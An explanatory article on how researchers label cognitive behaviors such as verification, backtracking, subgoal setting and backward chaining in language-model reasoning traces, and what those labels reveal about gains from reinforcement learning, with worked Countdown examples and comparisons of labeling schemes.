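# Labeling cognitive behaviors in reasoning traces, and what the labels say about gains from reinforcement learning

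## Reasoning traces and why researchers label them

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Many recent models write traces thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), in which they appear to plan, calculate, doubt a result, check it and sometimes start over. Researchers label the cognitive behaviors in these traces, which are recognizable problem-solving moves such as checking a result or abandoning an approach. The labels let researchers count the behaviors, compare models and study how the behaviors relate to performance. The term "cognitive behavior" describes only the text, whether or not a matching process takes place inside the model.

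*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In the problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the model has to find the total. The model restates the problem, works out that the white fiber comes to one bolt, and reaches three. Before giving that answer, it rereads the phrase "half that much", confirms that the phrase refers to the blue fiber, and adds up again. It also considers whether the phrase could mean half of the total and rejects that reading. A reader can easily see where the checking begins, but it is harder to say how many checks there are because the later ones largely repeat the first.

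### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A model's way of writing develops over several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it later built R1 on, with 14.8 trillion tokens. Many developers finish with mid-training, a late stretch of pretraining on selected data, often rich in mathematics or worked reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues text and may continue a question without answering it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when a template framed the question as part of a conversation with an assistant.

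Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) conventionally comes next. The model trains on example responses and learns to imitate them, so it cannot copy what they leave out. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argues in *DeepSeek-R1* that responses written by people often omit explicit reflection and verification. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows SFT, the model trains on its own attempts. The most relevant variant here is outcome-based RL, which rewards the model for a correct final answer without grading the intermediate steps.

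In outline, one round of outcome-based RL works as follows. The model samples a group of responses to the same question, and because sampling involves chance, the responses differ. A simple program compares each final answer with the reference answer and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then turns each reward into an "advantage":

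advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses out of sixteen are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response receives an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of correct responses more probable in their context and those of incorrect responses less probable, with limits that keep a single update from changing the model too much. Over thousands of steps, the model comes to write mostly the kinds of response that earned rewards.

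This procedure does not evaluate the reasoning itself. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a needless check in a trace that ends well is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many samples, moves that regularly accompany correct answers should become more common, but a move can also become more common only because it tends to occur alongside a useful one. This is one reason to be careful about crediting a behavior for a model's accuracy gains when both rise together during training.

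The procedure also needs at least one attempt to succeed. If all sixteen rewards are 0, no response stands out from the group and, as Liu and colleagues point out, RL has no signal from which to improve the model. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, extend this point to behaviors, saying that RL can amplify only those that appear in successful attempts. This is hard to dispute for a single training step but less certain for a whole run, because the model changes during training and may later produce behaviors that it almost never produced at the start.

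Developers do not always follow the conventional order. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying outcome-based RL directly to the base model without SFT first, a recipe now known as zero-RL. It trained R1 in four stages: SFT, RL, a second round of SFT that restarted from the base model with about 800,000 examples, and a final round of RL. Human annotators also rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek cautions in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect the company's engineering. It is therefore easier to tell where a behavior comes from in R1-Zero than in R1.

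### Search and think-aloud protocols

Psychologists faced a similar task decades earlier, with people instead of models. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked on both psychology and early artificial intelligence, wanted to explain how a person gets from a problem to its solution. *Human Problem Solving*, their account of the state of the theory in 1970, treats problem solving as search through a "problem space". Each node in the space is a state of knowledge: what the solver knows about the problem at that moment. An operator is a step that leads from one state to another. The solver has to choose both which operator to apply and where to apply it, since the solver can drop the current state and resume from an earlier one.

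One of Simon and Newell's examples is a puzzle in which letters stand for digits and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver is told that D is 5. That leaves 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters, and Simon and Newell estimate that someone who tested five a minute would need a month. Many people finish in ten minutes or less because they search selectively. Since D is 5, the right-hand column gives 5 + 5, so T must be 0 with 1 to carry, which narrows down the next column. In other tasks, such as proving theorems, people often compare their current state with the goal and look for a step that reduces the difference, a method called means-ends analysis. When the current state is preserved on paper or on a board, people tend to keep working from it and return to an earlier state only when they run into serious trouble.

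Many of the terms for describing reasoning traces have counterparts in this account. Backtracking resembles returning to an earlier node, and working backward from a target resembles using the goal to choose the next step. The match is loose, however, because Newell and Simon specified the states and operators for each task in enough detail to run them as a computer program, while a label such as "backtracking" is usually defined in only a sentence or two.

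These researchers asked people to talk while they worked, then analyzed the transcript, or "protocol", to find out which path each person had taken. Waterman and Newell (1971) describe the steps in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*. A typist transcribes the tape. The analyst divides the transcript into segments, each about a single topic, and extracts what the person knew and which operator they applied. The analyst then draws a "problem behavior graph", which shows the person's route through the problem space in chronological order. When one participant worked through the same column of the puzzle twice, the graph showed the second pass as a return to an earlier state.

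Coding of this kind was slow, and Waterman and Newell describe it as an informal art that each investigator practiced to suit their own needs. They tried to automate it with PAS-I, a program that took a segmented transcript of someone solving a letter-arithmetic puzzle and produced the graph. They hoped that fixed rules would make the analysis more objective as well as faster. Researchers who now ask one language model to label another model's traces have much the same hopes. They also face the same difficulties in deciding where to cut the text and how to tell whether the coding is right.

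It is also hard to establish what spoken reports are evidence of. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) offered a limited defense of such reports against psychologists who dismissed them as introspection. It treated a person's words as data for a theory to explain, like response times or eye movements, without assuming that the words accurately describe the process behind them. It also distinguished thinking aloud during a task from explaining afterward how one did it, which depends on memory and invites guesswork.

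One of their examples also applies to language models. If people say only that they used subgoals, this is weak evidence that they did, because they could say it without recalling how they solved the problem. Their report is much more convincing if they name specific subgoals that suit the problem and agree with the other evidence. Similarly, the words "let me verify this" in a trace are weaker evidence of checking than a second calculation written out in full.

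The analogy is limited because a model's trace influences the rest of its reasoning as well as recording it. The model generates each new token from the question and all the text it has written so far, whereas a person who thinks aloud ideally voices information they are already using and could solve the problem in silence. Training has also shaped the trace in a way that no experimenter shapes a participant's speech.

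Newell and Simon left open the question of where problem spaces and search strategies come from, and Ohlsson (2012) recounts that they suggested in the early 1970s that the field should turn to it. In 2025, researchers asked a version of that question about language models.

### The "aha moment"

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it used a template that only required the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The researchers avoided telling the model to reflect or use a particular strategy, and they rewarded only correct answers and the required format. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

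The passage that drew the most attention came from an intermediate version of the model. Asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, it squared both sides, rearranged the terms and got a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then restarted from the original equation, working step by step. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a striking case of RL leading a model to reconsider its approach, and describes reflection and the exploration of alternatives as behaviors that arose spontaneously.

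To support the claim, the researchers counted how often R1-Zero used ten reflective words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, the total had risen five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. These counts show that the model's wording changed, but they are weaker evidence of a change in behavior, since the list also included "but" and "however", which a model can use without reconsidering anything. Responses also became much longer over the same period, so the raw count of almost any common word would probably have risen.

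*Scientific American*'s *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who says R1 widely influenced that year's work on RL for language models, and teaching texts such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still present the "aha moment" as an intriguing observation. The R1 report left unclear whether RL created the habit of reflection or made it more frequent in a base model that already reflected now and then, and a single trace cannot settle this. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* lends some weight to the second possibility. It states that the pretraining data held so much mathematics and code that the base model had already been trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues soon reported that the base model produces words like "aha" and "wait" before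 any RL.

If RL creates these behaviors, a developer whose model fails to improve might reasonably try more RL. If RL mostly strengthens behaviors the model already has, the developer may do better to choose a different base model or change the data it is trained on before RL. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure the behaviors before, during and after RL, and searching for suggestive words measures them only crudely.

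### Countdown and the uses of a label

Much of this research relies on a number game called Countdown. The player gets a few numbers and has to combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number no more than once. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

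The same instance shows the behaviors in practice. A solver might notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and conclude that the other three numbers have to make 8, which is reasoning backward from the target. Making 8 becomes a subgoal, and 30 − 25 + 3 achieves it. Multiplying 8 × 4 to check the result is verification. Another solver might add 25, 3 and 4, get 32, and notice that 30 is unused. If the rules require using every number, this attempt fails, and the solver has to go back and try another.

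Countdown suits this work because it requires search but very little mathematical knowledge, so differences between models are less likely to reflect what each has memorized. The problem space is also small. With four numbers, a solver picks a pair, combines it in one of at most six ways, and repeats this until one number remains, which gives at most 3,888 sequences. A computer can run through them all almost instantly, and checking a proposed answer is even easier, so the reward is reliable and takes little compute. But because the task is so simple, a behavior that helps in Countdown may matter less where progress depends on knowledge or where no program can confirm the answer.

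Researchers hope to learn from labels on traces from Countdown and similar tasks how often a model checks a result or changes course in its text, and whether two models with similar scores approach a problem differently. They also want to know whether the labels predict gains from training. Gandhi and colleagues proposed that they do, after two base models of similar size improved by very different amounts under identical RL. Most of the evidence on this question comes from open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and mainly from mathematics and puzzles, so it is weaker evidence about the largest commercial systems.

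A behavior such as checking does not necessarily help a model reach the correct answer, even when the model does more of it. In one trace that Marjanović and colleagues reproduce, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It found the correct number, 720, near the start, then tried other ways of counting to confirm the result and got 240 and later 480.

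## Defining verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining

Many studies of cognitive behaviors in reasoning traces start from four definitions by Gandhi and colleagues. Verification is systematically checking intermediate results ("Let's verify this result by..."). Backtracking is explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error ("This approach won't work because..."). Subgoal setting is breaking a complex problem into manageable steps ("To solve this, we first need to..."). Backward chaining is starting from the desired outcome and working back toward what was given ("To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by...").

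Gandhi and colleagues chose these four behaviors because they depart from the linear reasoning common in language models, in which each step follows from the previous one. A trace that contains them looks more like a search. The behaviors also match strategies that people use in Countdown and in writing proofs. Being easy to spot in text makes them practical to label, but choosing behaviors this way favors those that models put into words. Gandhi and colleagues say the set is not exhaustive and mention making analogies as a possible addition. Other researchers have since used larger sets, such as the nine behaviors in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026).

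Papers define verification differently. Gandhi and colleagues define it as checking intermediate results, but the example they give their judge (the language model that labels the traces) compares a result with the target: "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which reuses their prompt, defines verification as checking the current result against the target. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) defines it as checking each step against established rules or data. Adding up a column of figures a second time, halfway through a problem, is verification if checking any intermediate result counts, but arguably not if the check must be against the target. The difference matters little in Countdown, where most checks involve the target, but it could matter a good deal in a long proof. Defining verification as checking a result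 already obtained against a rule, a constraint or the target covers both cases.

### A labeled Countdown trace

The following invented trace contains all four behaviors. The task is to make 84 from 3, 4, 7 and 9, using each number exactly once.

| Line | Text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to make 84 from 3, 4, 7 and 9, using each number once. | None | Restates the task |
| 2 | 9 × 7 = 63 and 4 × 3 = 12, which gives 63 + 12 = 75. | None | Ordinary calculation |
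| 3 | 75 is not 84. | Verification | Compares a result with the target |
| 4 | Starting with 9 × 7 isn't working, so I'll go back to the original numbers. | Backtracking | Abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier point |
| 5 | 84 is 7 × 12, so if I multiply by 7 last, the other numbers have to make 12. | Backward chaining | Starts from the target and works out what has to be true first |
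| 6 | So I'll look for a way to make 12 from 3, 4 and 9. | Subgoal setting | States an intermediate target before any work on it |
| 7 | 3 × 4 = 12. | None | Ordinary calculation |
| 8 | That leaves the 9 unused, which breaks the rules. | Verification | Compares a result with a constraint |
| 9 | I'll go back to 3, 4 and 9 and try dividing. | Backtracking | Drops 3 × 4 and returns to the point reached in line 6 |
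| 10 | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 and 3 × 4 = 12. | None | Ordinary calculation |
| 11 | Check: 9 ÷ 3 × 4 × 7 = 84, and every number appears once. | Verification | Tests the whole expression against the target and the rules |
| 12 | The answer is (9 ÷ 3) × 4 × 7. | None | States the result |

The labels depend on what each line does in the solution, and its wording is only a hint. A search for "check", "verify" and "wait" would find the verification in line 11 but miss the other two verifications and both cases of backtracking. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that keywords correlate only weakly with behaviors such as reflection and verification.

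### Boundaries between the labels

Real traces are rarely this clear-cut. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label the traces of a 15-billion-parameter model and wrote explicit rules for the difficult cases. Their prompt requires exactly one label for each step, and several definitions include a "Not this if" rule that distinguishes the label from similar ones.

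Checking a result and changing approach often occur together. If lines 3 and 4 were a single sentence, "That's 75, not 84, so I'll try something else," an annotator could reasonably label it verification, because it compares a result with the target, or backtracking, because the model changes its approach. Pardinas and colleagues limit verification to the check itself and label a change of approach after a failed check as backtracking. Backtracking requires the model both to acknowledge that something failed and to change its approach. Line 9 contains only the change, but the failure is in line 8, and according to the prompt, the two labels often fall on consecutive steps.

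The rule determines which behavior each part of the sentence shows, but a sentence left whole still gets only one label. The prompt tells the judge to pick the dominant behavior, so the check may go uncounted just because the sentence wasn't split. Zeng and colleagues describe a real trace with the same structure, which they call an attempt to verify followed by backtracking. After RL, Mistral-Small-24B substituted its first solution into the original expression, found that it failed and wrote "let's try another possibility".

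Other prompts define backtracking more loosely. In *DESIGNER* (2025), a prompt for rating web text defines it as realizing that a path won't work and going back to try a different one, but its examples include "Wait" and "I made a mistake". A judge that relied on the examples would label "Wait, is that right?" as backtracking even when the model then confirms its result without changing its approach. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) likewise defines backtracking as a change of direction but lists "Wait, that's wrong" as a sign of it.

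Small corrections are harder to label. A model might write "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" and carry on with the same plan. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' description of backtracking as text that contradicts and replaces an earlier step. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reproduces a similar judge prompt with a stricter criterion, whether the model "explicitly goes back to try a different approach", which this example does not meet. The stricter criterion seems more useful for studying search, since correcting a slip doesn't change the model's approach.

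A subgoal can look like an ordinary next step. If a model writes "First, let's multiply 9 by 7", one annotator may label it the start of a plan and another a calculation. The Apriel-Reasoner prompt requires the model to announce an intermediate target before working on it, and counts a step that only carries out a calculation as forward reasoning. But the prompt also lists "first, let's..." and "let's start by..." as phrases to look for, so a judge that relied on them could still label the multiplication as a subgoal. A helpful test is whether the line names a result that the model could fail to reach, as "make 12 from 3, 4 and 9" does, rather than just an operation, such as "multiply 9 by 7".

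*Critique-GRPO* (2025) draws this boundary differently, giving "Step 1... Step 2..." as an example of subgoal setting. By that standard, a model that numbers its steps would be credited with subgoal setting in almost every trace, whether or not it planned anything. Pardinas and colleagues would count a numbered step only if it stated a target. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of subgoal setting for the same model.

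Backward chaining is easy to confuse with ordinary algebra because the calculations can be identical. Line 5 of the Countdown trace divides 84 by 7 to get 12, as would a student solving 7x = 84. The student is only simplifying a given equation, whereas the model starts from the goal, 84, and works out what the other numbers must make for a final multiplication by 7 to reach it. Under the rule in *Apriel-Reasoner*, which follows this distinction, rewriting an expression is forward reasoning, while concluding from the goal what a variable must satisfy is backward chaining.

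Without the rule, one annotator might label every line that mentions the target, while another might label only lines containing the phrase "working backward". Even with the rule, an annotator has to know the problem's starting information and its goal. If line 5 had been only "84 ÷ 7 = 12", it could still be backward chaining in this puzzle, because 84 is the target. If 84 and 7 had both been given numbers, the same line would be an ordinary calculation.

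Backward chaining also overlaps with subgoal setting. *LAMBADA* (2022), which describes a method for logical reasoning with language models, uses the classical definition, in which a reasoner starts from the goal and repeatedly breaks it into subgoals until known facts prove or disprove them. To prove "Eric is nice", for example, the method finds a rule whose conclusion matches that goal and then tries to prove the rule's three conditions. Backward chaining in this sense produces subgoals whenever it applies a rule. In the invented trace, the two behaviors are on separate lines, because the model derives the need for 12 in line 5 and adopts it as a target in line 6. If the model had written "84 is 7 × 12, so let's make 12", Pardinas and colleagues' judge would have to choose one label. Gandhi and colleagues ask about each behavior separately, so their judge could count the sentence under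 both. The overlap may help explain why, in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a judge and a human rater agreed less about these two behaviors than about verification and backtracking.

Under one Apriel-Reasoner rule, the judge must change a step's label to "other" if the step's conclusion appeared earlier, even if the step looks like verification. The rule is meant to catch repetition, such as a model confirming the same answer for the fourth time. Read literally, it could also remove sound checks, since a successful check usually ends by confirming something the model has already stated. Line 11 repeats the product of 84 but also confirms for the first time that every number appears once. A failed check reaches a new conclusion and would keep its label, so a judge who applied the rule literally would undercount successful checks.

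### Backtracking as a return to an earlier state

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, define backtracking with the tools of search instead of relying on wording alone. They treat a task as a set of states and the possible moves between them. A linear trace passes through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, and succeeds if the last one is a goal. This becomes risky as traces get longer. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 steps of a solution are right only about 36% of the time. Backtracking offers a way to recover, through a move from the current state to an earlier one:

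s_i → s_j, where j < i

Cai and colleagues divide backtracking into two functions. The first is validation-driven pruning, in which the model checks s_i against the task's constraints and abandons the branch if it is a dead end. The second is state recovery, in which the model then returns to a valid earlier state, s_j, and takes a different step from there.

In the invented trace, a state could be the set of numbers still available. The model begins at s_0 with 3, 4, 7 and 9. In line 2 it moves to s_1 (3, 4 and 63), s_2 (12 and 63) and s_3 (only 75). It detects the dead end in line 3 and returns to s_0 in line 4. Pardinas and colleagues would label the detection as verification and the return as backtracking, so the two approaches describe the same events but differ on what counts as backtracking.

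The formal definition of backtracking includes the earlier step that the reasoning returns to, which the worded definitions leave out. In one of the training examples that Cai and colleagues constructed, the third step of a Countdown attempt gives 153, which is wrong. The text returns to step 2, where the running result was 200, then subtracts 76 instead and reaches the target of 124. This is a move from s_3 to s_2, and it keeps the work from the first two steps.

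Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL but no SFT on reasoning, and a trace from that model shows a different pattern. The model tries to make 194 from 2, 8, 14, 17 and 45 and fails in all seven attempts, starting again from the original numbers each time. The fifth attempt reaches 129 by nearly the same route as the second, and the seventh repeats the fourth and ends at 98. Cai and colleagues call such corrections "lazy" because the model redoes the whole calculation without finding the error. Under a verbal definition of backtracking, both traces contain it, and the failed one contains more. A record of states would show that the failed trace always returns to s_0 and sometimes repeats work.

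Using the notation still requires judgment, because someone has to decide what belongs in a state. If a state is only the set of available numbers, line 9 of the invented trace returns to s_0, as line 4 does, even though the plan to multiply by 7 at the end is still in place. If a state also includes what the solver has worked out, as in Newell and Simon's account, line 9 returns only to the point reached in line 6.

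Some researchers avoid the problem by having a program write the search in a fixed format. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a small language model from scratch on Countdown searches of this kind. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. The search multiplies 2 by 5 to get 10, but it must also use the 3, which gives 13 or 7. The text marks 13 as "unequal: No Solution" and names the node the search moves to next. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses a variant of Countdown in which a special BACK token marks each return to an earlier state.

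In these formats, a program can find every return without interpreting any prose. It can also compare the routes two searches took, which a count of backtracking labels cannot do. *Stream of Search* measured the overlap between two searches as the number of states they shared divided by the number of states in the longer one. The trained model overlapped most with a depth-first search, at 0.57, and did not closely follow any single strategy from its training data.

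The definitions differ even here. *Stream of Search* counts any move between already explored nodes as backtracking, even if no path has failed. A breadth-first search routinely makes such moves as it works through the options at each level. The state-based approach is also harder to apply outside puzzles. Cai and colleagues built their Countdown and Sudoku examples from a solver's search tree, but for general mathematics problems they had a stronger model rewrite worked solutions to include an error, its recognition and a recovery.

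### Implicit checking

Most of these definitions depend on the model writing out what it is doing, and a model can stop including these descriptions. Early in Countdown training by Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B wrote explicit verdicts, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one solution after another without comment until it found the right one. Gandhi and colleagues call this implicit solution checking.

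For the earlier puzzle, a trace in the later style might read "9 × 7 + 4 × 3 = 75. (9 + 4) × 7 − 3 = 88. 9 ÷ 3 × 4 × 7 = 84." An annotator who follows the definitions strictly would find no verification, since no result is explicitly compared with the target, and no backtracking, since there is no statement that the approach is changing. The trace still lists three candidates and ends with the correct one. A single trace could end there by luck, but if a model regularly stops at the right candidate, the target must be influencing when it stops, even though the model never writes out the comparison.

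The verification count can therefore fall while the search continues and accuracy holds steady or improves. A researcher who looked only at the labels might wrongly conclude that training had made the model less careful. They might also wrongly conclude that training had made a model more careful if it starts to write "too high" after each attempt, when it may only be writing out a comparison that already affected its output.

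*Stream of Search* had already described this choice between stating each operation of a search in the trace and leaving it implicit. Its researchers expected models to be more likely to internalize the operations left implicit. They wrote out the goal checks and the backtracking but omitted the rules for deciding which branches to skip. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) offers some evidence that a model can do without part of the text. It reports that models trained on shortened Countdown searches internalized some of the process with no loss of performance.

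One remedy is to label the search itself. Zeng and colleagues replaced backward chaining with "enumeration", a label that could capture a series of attempts made without commentary. In Countdown, a program could also count the distinct expressions the model tries, which would show whether the model was searching less or only commenting less on its search. This is much harder in a proof, where it may be unclear what counts as a candidate.

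## Choosing a wider or different set of labels

Gandhi and colleagues chose their four behaviors to study search in Countdown, and researchers who borrowed the set for other work soon changed it. Zeng and colleagues replaced backward chaining with enumeration when they labeled mathematics traces, and *Critique-GRPO* added summarization. Adapting the labels to the task is reasonable, but it makes results harder to compare. A model that works through one case after another could score high on Zeng and colleagues' four labels and zero on the original four, even if both scores are reported as rates of "cognitive behaviors".

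Adding a label can also change the counts of the others. When a judge has to give each step exactly one label, as in *Apriel-Reasoner*, some steps that would have received an old label get the new one instead. The judge might label "So we have 42 and 60, and both fit the question" as verification until summarization becomes an option. A judge that labels each behavior separately, like Gandhi and colleagues', could count the sentence as both. Exclusive labels suit questions about what share of a trace's steps each behavior takes up, because the shares add up to 100%, and about which behavior tends to follow which. For questions about which behaviors occur together, separate labels work better.

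Researchers also have to choose between taking labels from theory and discovering them in the traces. Labels from theory allow them to compare models with people, or to test a prediction using labels that nobody adjusted after seeing the results. Discovered labels are better for finding out how two models differ when no one knows what to look for. Labels fixed in advance are safer for testing whether a base model's behaviors predict its gains from RL, because a search through dozens of discovered features could easily turn up one that matches the gains by chance.

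Another choice is whether to label only the steps in a trace or also the links between them. Step labels alone are enough to count checks, but they don't show which result each check tested.

### Labels taken from theory

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, draw 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thinking and sort them into four groups. Four are invariants, properties that hold throughout valid reasoning, such as logical coherence. Five are meta-cognitive controls, which select and monitor the reasoning. Seven are representations, ways of organizing knowledge, such as by cause and effect. The other twelve are operations, which build, check and change those representations.

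Verification, backtracking and backward chaining are all operations in this scheme. Subgoal setting is split between "decomposition and integration", which covers dividing up the problem, and "goal management", which covers deciding what to aim for next. Li and colleagues also separate verification, which checks a particular step or conclusion, from evaluation, which judges whether the reasoning as a whole is on track. In the invented Countdown trace, "75 is not 84" is verification, and "Starting with 9 × 7 isn't working" is closer to evaluation. The four-behavior scheme has a label for that judgment only if the model also changes its approach, so it would not show that a model often notices its approach is failing and carries on anyway.

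The corpus has 192,212 model traces. For each one, GPT-4.1 marks the passages that show each element and scores the element as absent (0), partially present (1) or present (2). Most of the traces, 169,552, come from 16 text models that answered the same 10,597 problems. Another 4,660 come from a model that reasons about audio recordings. The remaining 18,000 concern images and come from a curated dataset. Some traces in that dataset began as templates that stronger models then refined, so the image traces are better evidence about training data than about how any one model reasons.

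To compare the models with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no specialist knowledge, ranging from well-defined story problems to open-ended case analyses. They collected 1,346 transcripts from volunteers recruited online, who thought aloud as they solved the problems, and 450 traces from 15 of the text models on the same problems.

The models' traces contained nearly every element found in the human ones. The main difference was in the monitoring and control of reasoning. Models most often began building a solution before working out what the problem involved, but in successful traces, both people and models first identified the problem's relevant features and constraints. When people went wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on what they did or didn't know, while the models' incorrect traces stayed highly coherent. On the open-ended problems,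 the models' traces also contained less self-monitoring than the human ones.

Comparing correct with incorrect human transcripts is probably more reliable than comparing rates between people and models, because the people spoke and software transcribed them, while the models wrote. The finding about order has some experimental support. When Li and colleagues instructed models to follow the sequence of elements typical of successful traces, the strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems. Weaker models lost accuracy, so the sequence may help only models that can already carry out the steps.

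A set this broad has disadvantages for studying RL. An invariant such as logical coherence is a property of a whole stretch of reasoning, so counting how often it "occurs" means little, though checks can at least be counted. Twenty-eight labels also create many more borderline cases than four. But a narrow set can leave whole areas unexamined. Li and colleagues surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 46% examined sequential organization, such as step-by-step reasoning, but few examined self-awareness.

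*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* uses a smaller set, designed to apply equally to text-only models and to models that also take images. It takes its three groups from research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking:

- **Control:** planning, goal tracking, hypothesis testing and self-correction
- **Monitoring:** uncertainty acknowledgment, confidence calibration and self-awareness
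- **Grounding:** evidence citation and knowledge alignment, meaning the use of suitable facts or methods from the subject

The judge marks each behavior as present or absent in the whole trace, so a trace with one self-correction gets the same label as a trace with thirty. This suits the paper's main question, which is whether answers are more often correct when a behavior is present. But if nearly every trace already contained the behavior, the labels would not show a change during training in how often it occurs within a trace.

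The scheme also labels seven kinds of failure for each type of model. Four apply to both: invalid inferences, skipped steps, reasoning made up to fit an answer, and correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. For text-only models, the judge also labels factual errors, misread questions and gaps in knowledge. Under a scheme that labels only moves that look useful, a trace full of checks and subgoals can look good even if its reasoning is unsound.

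Some of these labels evaluate the reasoning as well as describe it. To label confidence calibration, the judge has to decide how strong the reasoning is and whether the model's expressed certainty matches it. The judge also has the correct answer, which it needs to identify lucky guesses. But the answer could influence its other labels too, which could bias the relationship the paper reports between those labels and correctness.

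This scheme has no separate label for verification. One of the paper's examples of confidence calibration is a trace that solves 2⁸ = 4ˣ, substitutes x = 4 to confirm the result, and then confirms it again with logarithms. Gandhi and colleagues' judge would presumably count at least two verifications there. The nine labels can't be used to calculate how often a model checks its work, even though many of the traces they describe contain checks.

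### Labels discovered from the traces

A set chosen in advance can miss behaviors that no one expected. *Your thoughts tell who you are* describes a method for finding them, called LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), which builds a list of features that distinguish one model's traces from another's. It works as follows:

1. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which acts as the judge, reads two models' traces on the same question. It knows which trace came from which model, but only by code names such as "Omelet", so that it can't rely on what it has learned about the models. It names and defines the differences it finds.
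2. The judge labels more traces using these definitions. In one version, it records only whether each feature is present. In the other, it labels every sentence, which gives a count for each feature.
3. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learns to predict from these numbers which model wrote a trace.
4. The researchers test the predictions on new pairs of traces. When a prediction is wrong, the judge sees the pair with the correct sources and proposes features that were missing from the list.
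5. The judge labels another batch of 40 pairs with the longer list, and the statistical model trains again. The process ends when 20 rounds in a row bring no new features, or when it reaches a limit on the number of samples.

The researchers applied LOT to 24,444 traces from 12 open models on science, mathematics and code. Some of the features it found would be hard to predict. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose developers trained its reasoning only on coding tasks, responded to 20% of the questions in one mathematics test by writing a Python function. Two text-only Qwen3 models "visualized" molecules by writing out their structural formulas. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format. These format checks would count as verification under a broad definition, although they don't test whether the answer is right.

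To see whether the discovered features added anything, the researchers also trained the statistical model on the four behaviors from Gandhi and colleagues, with reworded definitions. They report 25 results for one model, AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which they compared with five others on five sets of questions. Averaging those results gives the following accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

| What the judge recorded | Four behaviors | LOT features |
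|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence in the trace | 60% | 72% |
| Count of labeled sentences | 77% | 85% |

The discovered features did better both times, but counting mattered at least as much as the choice of features. Counts of the four behaviors identified the source more accurately than the presence or absence of LOT's features. So two models may use much the same moves and differ mostly in how often they use them, and a study that records only presence would miss that difference. In a separate comparison of Qwen3-32B with smaller Qwen3 models, LOT beat the four behaviors by 11.7 percentage points on average. Some individual results are imprecise because the test set for competition mathematics had only 15 questions.

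These accuracies don't show that LOT describes reasoning better in general. It looks only for differences between models, so it would miss a behavior that both show equally often, however important that behavior is. It can also stop once it has found enough differences to tell the models apart. The prompt that asks for new features gives verification, backtracking, backward chaining and subgoal setting as examples, so LOT starts with some behaviors already suggested. The list of features does seem fairly stable, at least for the one pair of models the researchers tested. Five separate runs produced 93 features, which fell into 17 themes, and most themes appeared in at least four runs.

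A feature that identifies a model may be unrelated to how well the model performs, so the researchers tested whether changing the features changes accuracy. They had smaller Qwen3 models summarize their own traces, add or remove steps according to which features went with correct answers, and expand the summaries again. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test rose by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models. Those three also did better than with traces expanded from unedited summaries, which suggests that the edits helped. The fourth model did worse than with its original traces, apparently because summarizing had already damaged them.

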